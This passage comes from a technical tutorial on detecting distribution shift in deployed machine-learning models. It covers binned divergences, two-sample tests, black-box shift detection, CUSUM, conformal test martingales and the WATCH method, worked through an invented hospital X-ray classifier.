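The simplest measures divide a variable into bins. If $p_i$ is the share of the reference sample in bin $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the new batch, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* and the *population stability index* (PSI) are

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad \text{PSI}=\sum_i(q_i-p_i)\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The PSI is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. Suppose the shares of patients in three age bands change from 20%, 50% and 30% to 30%, 50% and 20%. The KL divergence is then 0.041 and the PSI is 0.081.

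Banks use the PSI to check whether their customers still resemble those behind a credit-scoring model. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, note that such rules are hard to justify statistically. One reason is that they ignore sample size. According to Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, the PSI of two samples of sizes $n$ and $m$ from the same distribution, with $B$ bins, approximately follows

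$$\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)\chi^2_{B-1}.$$

The average of $\chi^2_{B-1}$ is $B-1$. With ten bins and 100 images in each sample, the PSI therefore averages about 0.18 when nothing has changed, and a threshold of 0.1 would usually cause a false alarm.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 observations in each sample and at least five expected observations in each bin. The PSI and KL divergence fail if a bin is empty in the new batch. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids this by comparing each sample with the average of the two, but it can be less sensitive. In a simulation with 200 observations in each sample, it detected a shift 27% of the time, compared with 32% for the other two.

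Continuous variables don't need bins. If $F_p(z)$ and $F_q(z)$ are the shares of the two samples with values up to $z$, the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic* is the largest gap between these curves, and the *Wasserstein distance* is the area between them:

$$D=\sup_z|F_p(z)-F_q(z)|,\qquad W=\int|F_p(z)-F_q(z)|\,dz.$$

Suppose the reference values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the new values are 2, 3, 4 and 8. Then $D=0.25$ and $W=(1+1+1+4)/4=1.75$. If the 8 were an 80, $D$ would still be 0.25 but $W$ would rise to 19.75. The Wasserstein distance measures how far values have moved, in the variable's own units, but a single extreme value can dominate it.

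Tests on one variable at a time can miss a change in how variables relate to each other. For example, two features may become strongly correlated while each keeps the same distribution. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole vectors using a *kernel* $\kappa(x,x')$, a measure of similarity such as $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\sigma}$:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j).$$

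The first two terms are the average similarities within the reference sample and within the new batch, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If the averages are 0.60 within each sample and 0.55 between them, the result is $0.60+0.60-2\times0.55=0.10$. To find the p-value, the developer pools the two samples, randomly divides them into groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD. The developer repeats this many times. The p-value is the rank of the original result among the shuffled ones, just as a conformal p-value is the rank of a score.

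A developer can also train a *domain classifier* to tell old data from new, using half of each sample for training and the other half to measure accuracy. If the samples come from one distribution and are equally large, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 500 test images, an accuracy above about 54% would be significant at the 5% level. If the old images outnumber the new ones two to one, a classifier that always predicts "old" is 67% accurate. The developer should then balance the samples or find the p-value by shuffling the labels, as *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) does.

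| Measure | Typical use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | Checking customer attributes and scores in credit scoring | Depends on the bins |
| KL divergence | Comparing class frequencies with a fixed standard | Depends on the direction of comparison |
| KS statistic | Testing each output of a classifier | Ignores how far values have moved |
| Wasserstein distance | Following a measured quantity, such as X-ray exposure | Sensitive to extreme values |
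| MMD | Comparing feature vectors from a network | Slow with large samples |
| Domain classifier accuracy | Finding subtle changes in images | Uses up new data for training |

### Black-box shift detection

Images have too many pixels for most of these tests to work well directly. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, therefore reduce each image to a few numbers before testing:

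1. Fit a model on the training data that turns each input into $K$ numbers. This can be the deployed classifier, with its softmax probabilities as the numbers.
2. Run the model on held-out validation inputs and on the new inputs.
3. Compare the two sets of outputs with a separate KS test for each of the $K$ numbers.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$.

As when setting alarm thresholds, the developer should not use the training inputs in the second step, because the classifier is more confident on them, which could cause an alarm when the inputs have not shifted.

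The division by $K$ in the last step is the *Bonferroni correction*. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$ of the time. At 0.5% each, the ten rates add up to 5%, so the chance of any false alarm can't exceed 5%, even if the outputs depend on one another.

Using the classifier's outputs in this way is called *black-box shift detection*, because it doesn't require access to the inside of the classifier. The classifier is a fixed function, so a change in the distribution of its outputs always means that the inputs have changed. The method assumes label shift, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes, and in that case the reverse also holds under a mild condition. If $C_{jk}$ is the probability that the classifier answers $j$ when the correct class is $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the frequency of class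 $k$, the frequencies of its answers are

$$\Pr(\hat y=j)=\sum_k C_{jk}\,\pi_k.$$

Under label shift, $\pi$ changes but $C$ does not. If $C$ is invertible, any change in $\pi$ changes the frequencies of the answers. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of pneumonia cases and 10% of other patients. If pneumonia rises from 10% to 20% of patients, the share of flagged patients rises from 18% to 26%. If the classifier flagged half of each group, $C$ would not be invertible, and the share would stay at 50%.

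Other shifts can leave the outputs unchanged, as in the cases Badea and colleagues constructed. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to know how well the outputs would reveal shifts that violate the label-shift assumption.

### The 2018 study

Rabanser and colleagues fitted the models on training images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compared validation images with altered test images. The alterations included noise, rotation, adversarial changes and the removal of images from one class. They applied most alterations at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They repeated each experiment with five random splits, set $\alpha$ to 0.05 and varied the number of test images from 10 to 10,000. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected.

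| What they tested | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS tests | 19% | **47%** | 70% | **79%** |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted classes only, chi-squared test | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | **21%** | 51% | **67%** |
| Features from an untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not tested |

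The softmax outputs did best overall, even though many of the shifts violated the label-shift assumption. The predicted classes alone did much worse because they discard the classifier's confidence. The domain classifier was at a disadvantage with few images because it needed half of them for training.

These percentages depend on the shifts the researchers chose. Tests on the softmax outputs detected severe noise in 63% of cases using 100 images, but weak noise in only 10% of cases even using 10,000. They also detected only 7% of the missing-class shifts using 100 images, although the method was designed for this kind of shift. These shifts were probably hard to detect because they were small. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the images, so removing 10% of the zeros lowers their share by only about one percentage point.

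The tests also detected more shifts when a larger share of the images was altered. When the researchers altered 10% of the images, the tests detected 25% of shifts from 100 images and 66% from 10,000. When they altered all of them, the figures were 64% and 86%. This is because the KS statistic measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and if 90% of a batch comes from the old distribution, the cumulative distribution of any output can move by at most 0.10. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when only a small share of the inputs has changed.

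*Failing Loudly* also reports tests on unaltered datasets. MNIST's original split into training and test images was supposed to be random, but the tests found a difference, most visibly in the sixes. Those in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A direct comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$, far below the significance threshold of $6.4\times10^{-5}$, which was corrected for testing 784 pixels. The difference did not appear to harm the classifier.

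The COIL-100 dataset, which contains photographs of 100 objects from many angles, gave a similar result. The researchers trained a classifier on views from 0° to 175° and tested it on views from 180° to 355°. The tests clearly detected the change, but the classifier remained as accurate as before. When they shuffled the angles between the two sets, the tests found no shift.

### Later evidence on outputs and features

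Medical imaging gives a clearer example of shifts that tests on softmax outputs miss. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared KS tests on a classifier's outputs with MMD tests on image features, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. The output tests were better at detecting changes in how common a disease was. But they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, and only 25% of scanner changes in batches of 250 mammography exams. Nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80% of those scanner changes.

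Detection also depended on the choice of features. Features from the diagnostic classifier often missed changes in the proportion of women, because the classifier had been trained only to identify disease. Features from *self-supervised* networks, which learn from images without labels, worked much better. They detected an average of 85% of these changes from 250 images and all of them from 1,000. A self-supervised network trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as one trained on medical images, so a hospital may not have to train its own.

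Roschewitz and colleagues recommend using both tests. For a classifier with ten outputs, this gives eleven p-values, so the Bonferroni level for each is $0.05/11\approx0.0045$. With 1,000 images, the combined test detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. Its false-alarm rate stayed near 5% except on the mammograms, where it was somewhat higher.

They then use the two tests to identify the kind of shift. They estimate the new class frequencies from the classifier's outputs and resample the reference images to match. If the difference in features disappears, they conclude that only the class frequencies changed. If it remains, the images have changed, and the class frequencies probably have too if the outputs differed before the adjustment but not after. With 1,000 images, this method correctly identified 95% of pure changes in disease frequency and 85% of mixed shifts.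 It cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, because both change the images.

Domain classifiers have also done better than the 2018 results suggest. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, they outperformed the softmax tests and a version of MMD with a learned kernel. A domain classifier trained on 1,000 retinal images from each distribution detected a shift to lower-quality images in 81% of trials with 100 test images and in every trial with 500. Only the domain classifier detected a shift to only female patients, but it needed 30,000 training images to do so in 79% of trials.

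The extra training data explains much of the difference from Rabanser and colleagues' result, since their domain classifier was trained on half of a small batch. The type of network also matters, as a small four-layer network detected the quality change only 18% of the time from 500 test images. A hospital with 500 new images a day could therefore start with the softmax tests, which need no new images for training, and add a domain classifier once it has collected several days' images.

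### Benchmarks from 2026

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the 2018 study. Its detection rates for KS tests on pixels, KS tests on random projections and MMD differed from the original rates by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. It did not repeat the tests on softmax outputs, which had done best in the original study.

Pullu and colleagues also used artificial data streams in which the relation between inputs and labels changed while the distribution of inputs stayed the same. In two of the five families of streams, KS tests on each variable detected no shifts, while MMD detected all of them. But they included the labels among the variables, so these results don't show that MMD can detect concept shift from unlabelled inputs.

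Pullu and colleagues ran their largest test on 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They changed the relation between the data and an artificial label, then compared successive parts of the table with a fixed reference. The KS tests raised an alarm every time, even when the researchers had changed nothing. Two of the eleven variables were identifiers, which differed between the reference and the new data because the rows came from different parts of the table. This alone produced a gap of about 0.20, while the real shift produced one of about 0.06. The researchers have not yet separated the effect of the identifiers from that of the sampling. In either case, a developer should remove record numbers and dates before testing and sample old and new data in the same way.

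A faster approximation of MMD did better. It detected 80% of the shifted parts and raised false alarms on 3% of the others when the change affected roughly 5% to 10% of labels, but it detected nothing when the change affected less than 0.6%. These figures come from a single run of each scenario.

Tests can detect a large shift from a very small batch. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to others. One network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on a new collection. Single-image scores separated the two collections poorly, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77, but some batch tests detected the shift reliably from 16 images, and most needed 32 or 64. But these detection rates are hard to interpret because the study measured them only on shifted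 batches, so a test that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

### Significance and size in the X-ray example

The invented X-ray classifier has ten outputs, so an overall level of 0.05 gives a Bonferroni level of 0.005 for each. With $K$ outputs, $n$ reference images and $m$ new ones, the KS test raises an alarm when the largest gap exceeds approximately

$$D_{\text{crit}}=\sqrt{\frac12\ln\frac{2K}{\alpha}}\;\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1m}.$$

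For 999 reference images and 500 new ones, the alarm threshold is $1.73\times0.0548\approx0.095$. Suppose 70% of the reference images have a pneumonia probability below 0.2, but only 58% of the new images do. The gap is 0.12, so the test raises an alarm. If 63% of the new images were below 0.2 and no other gap were larger, the largest gap would be 0.07 and the test would not raise an alarm.

A real shift of 0.095 would raise an alarm only about half the time, because random variation makes the measured gap smaller or larger than the true one. The true gap has to be around 0.13 for the test to detect it about 90% of the time. If only 5 of the 500 images are OOD, they can move the cumulative distribution by at most 0.01, which the test will almost never detect, so the hospital still needs a detector for single images.

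With 100,000 images on each side, a gap of 0.008 triggers an alarm. The test would detect a fall from 70% to 69% in the share of images below 0.2, although such a small change may not matter. The PSI has the same problem. With ten bins, its 5% significance threshold is 0.051 for 999 images on one side and 500 on the other, but only 0.0003 for 100,000 on each side.

A small p-value is evidence that a difference exists, but it does not directly measure the size of the difference. The hospital should therefore also look at the gap, and could decide in advance to investigate only significant gaps larger than, say, 0.05. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose two other measures of size for large samples, an effect size and the overlap between the two distributions. For binned data, the overlap is $\sum_i\min(p_i,q_i)$. In the earlier example with three age bands, it is $0.2+0.5+0.2=0.9$, so the distributions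 are 90% the same. The hospital needs a separate check to find out whether a shift of any size does harm.

### Choosing the batch, the reference sample and the alarm level

The developer can use the formula for $D_{\text{crit}}$ to choose sample sizes before collecting any data. This table gives the gap needed for an alarm with ten outputs and an overall level of 0.05:

| Reference images | 100 new images | 500 new images (one day) | 3,500 new images (one week) |
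|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.18 | 0.095 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.078 | 0.030 |

The smaller of the two samples limits the test's sensitivity. For daily batches, 10,000 reference images are somewhat better than 999, but 100,000 bring almost no further gain. With 999 reference images, even an unlimited number of new images could not lower the required gap below 0.055.

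Testing larger batches detects smaller shifts but can delay the alarm. Suppose a new scanner causes a gap of 0.20 from its first day. A daily test would probably detect it that evening. A weekly batch that includes only one day of the new images would have a gap of $0.20/7\approx0.03$, too small for an alarm with 999 reference images. The hospital could run both tests and split the permitted false alarms equally between them.

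Lowering the overall alarm level from 5% to 1% raises the required gap for daily batches only slightly, from 0.095 to 0.107, and reduces false alarms from one day in 20 to one in 100. These rates apply to each batch separately, so a hospital that tests every day will eventually have a false alarm, and monitoring over time therefore needs other methods. Reusing the reference sample also makes the daily results correlated. With 999 reference images and 500 new ones, a third of the random variation in the gap comes from the reference sample and recurs every day. If that sample is unrepresentative by chance, false alarms will tend to come in clusters.

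The developer must also choose which features to test. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the same data can give different test results in different feature spaces. The developer should fix the features, test and significance level before looking at the new data, because trying several combinations and keeping the one with the smallest p-value would raise the false-alarm rate.

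### Cycles and correlated images

Two-sample tests assume that ordinary new inputs vary in the same way as the reference sample. This assumption fails if the inputs follow a daily, weekly or seasonal cycle and a batch covers only part of it. In the Trendyol data, every test peaked at one point where the researchers had changed nothing, and they attributed the peak to daytime traffic patterns.

Suppose portable scanners take 20% of X-rays at the two source hospitals on weekdays and 60% at weekends. A reference sample spread over whole weeks contains about 31% portable images. An ordinary Saturday differs from it by 29 percentage points, which is easily enough to trigger an alarm if the outputs reflect the type of scanner. To avoid this, the developer can compare Saturdays with earlier Saturdays or test whole weeks at a time. The reference sample should also cover a full year to account for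 seasonal changes. If all the reference images come from summer, the first winter will probably trigger an alarm because pneumonia becomes more common.

Correlated images can also cause false alarms. If 500 new images come from 125 patients with four nearly identical images each, the batch contains little more information than 125 images. The KS test would still use the threshold for 500, and its false-alarm rate for each output could be about 27% instead of 0.5%. Keeping only one image per patient prevents this. In an MMD test, the developer can instead keep each patient's images together when shuffling, as Roschewitz and colleagues did with the four images of each mammography exam.

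Running the test on past days that staff consider normal is a good check for both problems. At a 5% level, about 3 of 60 such days should raise an alarm. If 10 do, the developer should look for a cycle, correlated images or a difference in how the two samples were collected. The developer can also set the threshold from these past days, as Pullu and colleagues did for their faster version of MMD. They used the 99th percentile of 29 unshifted batches, which is too few to guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate. By the same ranking argument as for conformal p-values, that guarantee requires at least 99 ordinary batches, or more than three months of daily batches.

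## Monitoring a stream of inputs over time

If each of thirty independent daily tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is $1-0.95^{30}\approx79\%$. The developer could divide each test's 5% rate by thirty, which in the invented X-ray example would raise the gap needed for an alarm from 0.095 to 0.119. But this requires fixing the number of tests in advance, and a deployed model often has no planned end date. Each test also uses only that day's data, so a gap of 0.08 would not trigger an alarm even if it appeared every day for a month. Sequential methods accumulate evidence across inputs or days.

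### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories have used *control charts* since the 1920s. An engineer plots a measurement over time and investigates any point more than three standard deviations from the usual mean. If the measurements are normally distributed, about one in 370 ordinary points falls outside these limits and causes a false alarm. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, warns that industrial data are often not normal. With an exponential distribution, for example, about one in 55 ordinary points exceeds the upper limit.

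A control chart treats each point separately, which makes it slow to reveal a small but lasting change. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, an alarm takes about 44 points on average. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up the deviations instead. If $z_t$ is the latest deviation in standard deviations, then

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k),$$

and CUSUM raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds $h$. Subtracting $k$ keeps the sum near zero while nothing has changed. For independent normal measurements with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, CUSUM detects the same rise after about 10 points and has a false alarm about once in 940 points. Lowering $h$ to 4 shortens the *detection delay* to about 8 points, but false alarms then occur about once in 340 points.

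*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes that such methods make strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. Conformal p-values don't require knowing the distribution of ordinary scores.

### Betting that something has changed

A *conformal test martingale* expresses evidence as the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets that the stream has changed:

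1. Start with a capital of $S_0=1$.
2. Turn each new input into a conformal p-value. In an unchanged stream, these p-values should be independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Before seeing the $n$-th p-value, choose a bet, which is a function $f_n(p)\ge0$ with $\int_0^1 f_n(p)\,dp=1$. The choice may depend on earlier p-values.
4. Multiply the capital by the result, so that $S_n=S_{n-1}\,f_n(p_n)$.
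5. Raise an alarm once the capital reaches $1/\alpha$.

The condition on the integral makes each bet fair. If the p-value is uniform, the gambler's expected capital after the bet equals the capital before it, which is the defining property of a martingale.

Consider a bet that multiplies the capital by 1.5 when $p\le0.5$ and by 0.5 otherwise. Both outcomes are equally likely in an unchanged stream, so the average multiplier is 1. For five invented p-values, the capital changes as follows:

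| p-value | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Capital | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 |

Suppose a new scanner makes p-values of at most 0.5 occur 75% of the time. The logarithm of the capital then grows by an average of

$$0.75\ln1.5+0.25\ln0.5\approx0.131$$

per image. At this rate, the capital reaches 100 after $\ln(100)/0.131\approx35$ images. At 500 images a day, this is less than two hours' worth.

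The false-alarm limit comes from *Ville's inequality*. In an unchanged stream,

$$\Pr(S_n\ge1/\alpha\text{ for some }n)\le\alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the capital reaches 100. Fair bets cannot increase the average capital, no matter when the gambler stops, so the average is still at most 1. If more than 1% of such gamblers reached 100, their capital alone would raise the average above 1. The 1% limit applies to the whole stream, so the hospital can check the capital after every image without raising the chance of a false alarm above 1%.

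A fair bet can still miss a shift. If only 60% of the p-values are at most 0.5, the bet above loses capital in the long run, while multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would bring the capital to 100 after about 230 images. Developers usually combine several bets because they don't know the size or direction of a shift in advance. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes the Simple Jumper, which divides the capital among three accounts with the bets $1+\varepsilon(p-0.5)$, where $\varepsilon$ is −1, 0 or 1. One account gains from small p-values, one gains from large ones, and one does not bet. At each step, the Simple Jumper redistributes 1% of the total capital equally among them.

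They tested it on models trained on white wines to predict quality ratings. The stream switched from white to red after 1,000 wines. With a threshold of 100, the median detection delay was 55 red wines when the score was a neural network's signed prediction error, which requires the true ratings. The median delay was 29 when the score was the distance to the nearest training wine, which doesn't require ratings.

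### Online p-values and fixed calibration sets

Ville's inequality requires each p-value to be uniform given the earlier ones. Vovk and colleagues achieve this with *online* p-values, which rank each score among all the scores so far, including its own:

$$p_n=\frac{|\{i\le n:s_i>s_n\}|+\theta_n\,|\{i\le n:s_i=s_n\}|}{n}.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. In an exchangeable stream, these p-values are exactly independent and uniform, because the rank of the newest score contains no information about the order of the earlier ones. In the invented X-ray example, the stream would start with the 999 calibration images, and each new image would join them.

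The p-values in the section on alarm thresholds instead compare every new image with the same 999 calibration images, so they share one sampling error. For about one calibration set in five, the share of ordinary images that score above the calibration median is at least two percentage points away from 50%. If it is 52%, a gambler who has learned to multiply the capital by 1.04 for each image above the median and by 0.96 for each of the others gains about 0.0008 per image in log capital. The capital would reach 100 after about 5,800 images, or twelve days, even though the distribution of images had not changed.

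Software makes this easy to overlook. Hennhöfer and colleagues' example code for their package's martingales computes the p-values from a fixed calibration set. They warn that Ville's limit holds only if the sequential p-values are conditionally valid, and call their own fixed-set results illustrative. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of at most 1% for four classifiers with a fixed set of 500 scores. But the test streams without a shift were drawn at random from those same 500 scores, so the check left out the sampling error that causes the problem.

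Online p-values have the opposite weakness, because after a shift the new scores join the reference data and begin to look normal. At 500 images a day, the new scores would make up half of the X-ray developer's reference data after two days. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that the p-values therefore drift back toward uniformity. In one of the wine experiments, the capital stopped growing once red wines had become what Vovk and colleagues call "a new normal".

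Two recent methods keep the reference data fixed and correct the bets. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a method by Shaer and colleagues that includes a penalty for error in the estimated reference distribution. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the need for such a margin by using the exact probability of the next rank given the earlier ones. Suppose there are $n$ calibration scores and $m$ earlier new ones, and $c$ of the new ones fell between two neighbouring calibration scores. In an unchanged stream, the next score falls there with probability

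$$\frac{c+1}{n+m+1},$$

because the next score is equally likely to fall into any of the $n+m+1$ gaps between earlier scores, and $c+1$ of those gaps lie in this interval. A bet that is fair under these probabilities restores Ville's limit without adding shifted images to the reference data.

### Evidence lost during a quiet period

Fair bets keep the average capital at 1, but a typical gambler loses nearly everything. With the 1.5-or-0.5 bet, the log capital falls by about 0.144 per ordinary image, so after a day of 500 ordinary images the capital is about $10^{-31}$. If the scanner changes the next morning, the gambler needs about 550 images to recover the loss. Vovk and colleagues found a median capital of $10^{-1720}$ for the Simple Jumper after a million simulated ordinary inputs.

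The remedy is to let the evidence restart. Vovk and colleagues use a CUSUM version and a *Shiryaev–Roberts* version, which replace the capital with

$$\gamma_n=\max_{i<n}\frac{S_n}{S_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\psi_n=\sum_{i<n}\frac{S_n}{S_i}.$$

The first is the capital of a gambler who started at the best possible moment, and the second is the total capital of gamblers who started at every moment. With a threshold of $c$, the average wait for a false alarm is at least $c$ inputs. This guarantee is weaker than Ville's limit, because a false alarm will eventually occur. The wait also varies a lot. In simulations with a threshold of one million, the average was 1.125 million inputs, but a quarter of the false alarms came before 320,000 inputs.

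A *restart mixture*, also in the package by Hennhöfer and colleagues, keeps the lifetime limit. One way to build it is to reserve a share $1/(i(i+1))$ of the initial capital for a gambler who starts at input $i$. These shares sum to 1, so the total is still fair. The table compares the three approaches for the invented scanner change and the 1.5-or-0.5 bet, using average growth.

| Method | False-alarm limit | Delay if the change comes first | Delay after 1 quiet day | Delay after 100 quiet days |
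|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary martingale, threshold 100 | 1% over the whole stream | 35 images | 585 images | 55,000 images |
| Restart mixture, threshold 100 | 1% over the whole stream | 40 images | 130 images | 200 images |
| CUSUM version, threshold 182,500 | Average wait of at least a year | 93 images | 93 images | 93 images |

For the CUSUM version, doubling the minimum average wait for a false alarm adds only about five images to the detection delay. Software should calculate the CUSUM statistic as $\gamma_n=f_n(p_n)\max(\gamma_{n-1},1)$, because the capital itself eventually becomes too small to store. In a simulation by Vovk and colleagues, this happened shortly before the 200,000th input.

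Learning the bet from past data may not solve the problem. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* notes that a common learning method is designed to match the best constant bet in hindsight. If 10,000 ordinary images come before 500 shifted ones, that bet is close to not betting.

### WATCH

An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm for any departure from exchangeability, even a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm for more serious changes. One example is a hypothetical model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. An increase in young adults, whose risk is easy to predict, would be a mild covariate shift. An influx of patients much older than those in the training data would be an extreme covariate shift, and a new microbe that caused unusually severe illness in children would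 produce a concept shift.

WATCH runs two martingales. The main one scores the model's error, such as the difference between the predicted and true values, so it needs the correct answer for each input. The second uses only the inputs and scores each by its distance from its nearest neighbours. When the second martingale crosses a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and uses its probabilities to weight the calibration examples, as in weighted calibration. If the weights account for the shift, the main martingale's p-values become roughly uniform again and its capital stops growing. The two results together suggest a cause:

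| Martingale on inputs | Main martingale | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift |

This diagnosis can be wrong. If a new scanner arrived in the same week as a stricter definition of an enlarged heart, both martingales could raise an alarm, and the table would suggest only a covariate shift. An alarm can also mean that the weights are poorly estimated. In a simulation by Prinster and colleagues, the main martingale raised an alarm when the weights came from a logistic regression that could not separate the old inputs from the new ones, but it adapted to the same shift when the weights came from a neural network.

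The WATCH experiments used tabular data about medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors. In one mild shift, the medical data moved toward younger and better-educated patients after the 500th of 3,000 test examples. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH narrowed the intervals and raised no alarm.

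Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on CIFAR-10 images. It raised no alarm when they brightened some of the images slightly or moderately, but it did when they brightened about 70% of them severely. In tests with several kinds of image corruption, WATCH reduced the average number of unnecessary alarms from 25.4 to 7.3 on handwritten digits and from 34.3 to 12.2 on mildly altered CIFAR-10 images. It missed slightly more real changes (2.9 versus 2.4 on the digits, and 6.6 versus 5.9 on CIFAR-10).

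The experiments on detection delay created concept shifts by changing the correct answers from the 100th example after deployment. The main baselines were methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track how often prediction intervals miss the true value. The table gives the average number of examples between the change and the alarm over 200 runs. The first three methods have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the last two raise a false alarm after 20,000 examples on average.

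| Method | Medical spending | Bicycle rentals | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WATCH | 116 | 190 | 173 |
| Ordinary conformal martingale | 115 | 192 | 170 |
| Sequential test of interval errors | 537 | 603 | 803 |
| WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| Change detection on interval errors | 111 | 154 | 193 |

WATCH and the ordinary martingale were both more than three times as fast at detecting changes as the baseline, a sequential test of interval errors. WATCH's advantage over the ordinary martingale here is that it raises fewer unnecessary alarms. With restarts, WATCH's lead over the baseline is smaller, and it disappears on the bicycle data, although Prinster and colleagues describe their method as significantly faster. The baseline took 82 to 216 seconds to run, while WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts took less than one second.

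WATCH's false-alarm guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Once it starts weighting, it stops adding new examples to the calibration set, so its p-values are no longer independent. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then requires the calibration scores to match the true distribution exactly. They also corrected their main theorem after a review with the AI model Claude Opus 5 revealed a missing condition. That condition holds for the covariate shifts that WATCH tests, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

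### Slow drift, dependent inputs and blind spots

Some hospitals might compare each day with the previous week so that the reference data stay current. This *moving reference window* can hide a slow drift. Suppose the average score in the invented example rises by 0.002 standard deviations a day. The drift then puts each day only 0.008 above the average of the previous seven, while chance alone causes differences of about 0.048. A one-sided 5% test would raise an alarm on about 7% of days, compared with 5% without drift, although the scores would rise by 0.73 standard deviations in a year. A test against a fixed sample, the original 999 images, would usually detect the drift by day 100, when it reaches 0.2, but it may also raise alarms for ordinary seasonal changes. The hospital could use both tests and treat an alarm from the fixed sample alone as a sign of gradual or seasonal change.

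The bets are no longer fair when inputs are dependent. If every patient has four nearly identical images, the four p-values are almost the same, so the 1.5-or-0.5 bet multiplies the capital by either $1.5^4\approx5.06$ or $0.5^4\approx0.06$ per patient. Three wins in a row are enough to reach 100, and the chance that the first three patients are all wins is one in eight, so the false-alarm rate is at least 12.5% rather than the nominal limit of 1%. As with batch tests, using one image per patient prevents this.

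Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches to remove irrelevant patterns in their order. For example, shuffling each day's X-rays would hide that portable scans mostly arrive in the morning, but it would not remove weekly cycles.

A martingale also cannot detect a shift that leaves its scores unchanged. The distance to the nearest training wine does not use the quality ratings, so it would miss a change in how people rate the same wines. A score based on prediction errors can miss a new mix of wines if the model predicts them equally well, which Vovk and colleagues consider reasonable because the model then needs no retraining. Discarding part of the score can also delay detection. When they used the size of a random forest's error without its sign, the median delay rose from 70 wines to 222.

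The choice of bet can also cause the test to miss some shifts. The Simple Jumper depends only on how far above or below 0.5 each p-value is, so a shift that produces equal numbers of very small and very large p-values may give none of its accounts a lasting gain. A bet that gains from both very small and very large p-values would detect this shift.

### A p-value chart for operators

Many hospital staff will not want to interpret a gambler's capital. Burger proposes plotting the conformal p-value over time, with a line at $\alpha$. A point below the line means the current state is unusual compared with past normal operation. The operator does not need to understand the score, and can see that a p-value of 0.001 is stronger evidence than one of 0.04.

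The chart would be easier to use with one point per day than with one per X-ray, because with a line at 0.05, many X-rays would fall below the line even on an ordinary day. The developer could rank each day's average score among the averages of earlier normal days, but would need 370 of those days to match the false-alarm rate of a three-standard-deviation control chart.

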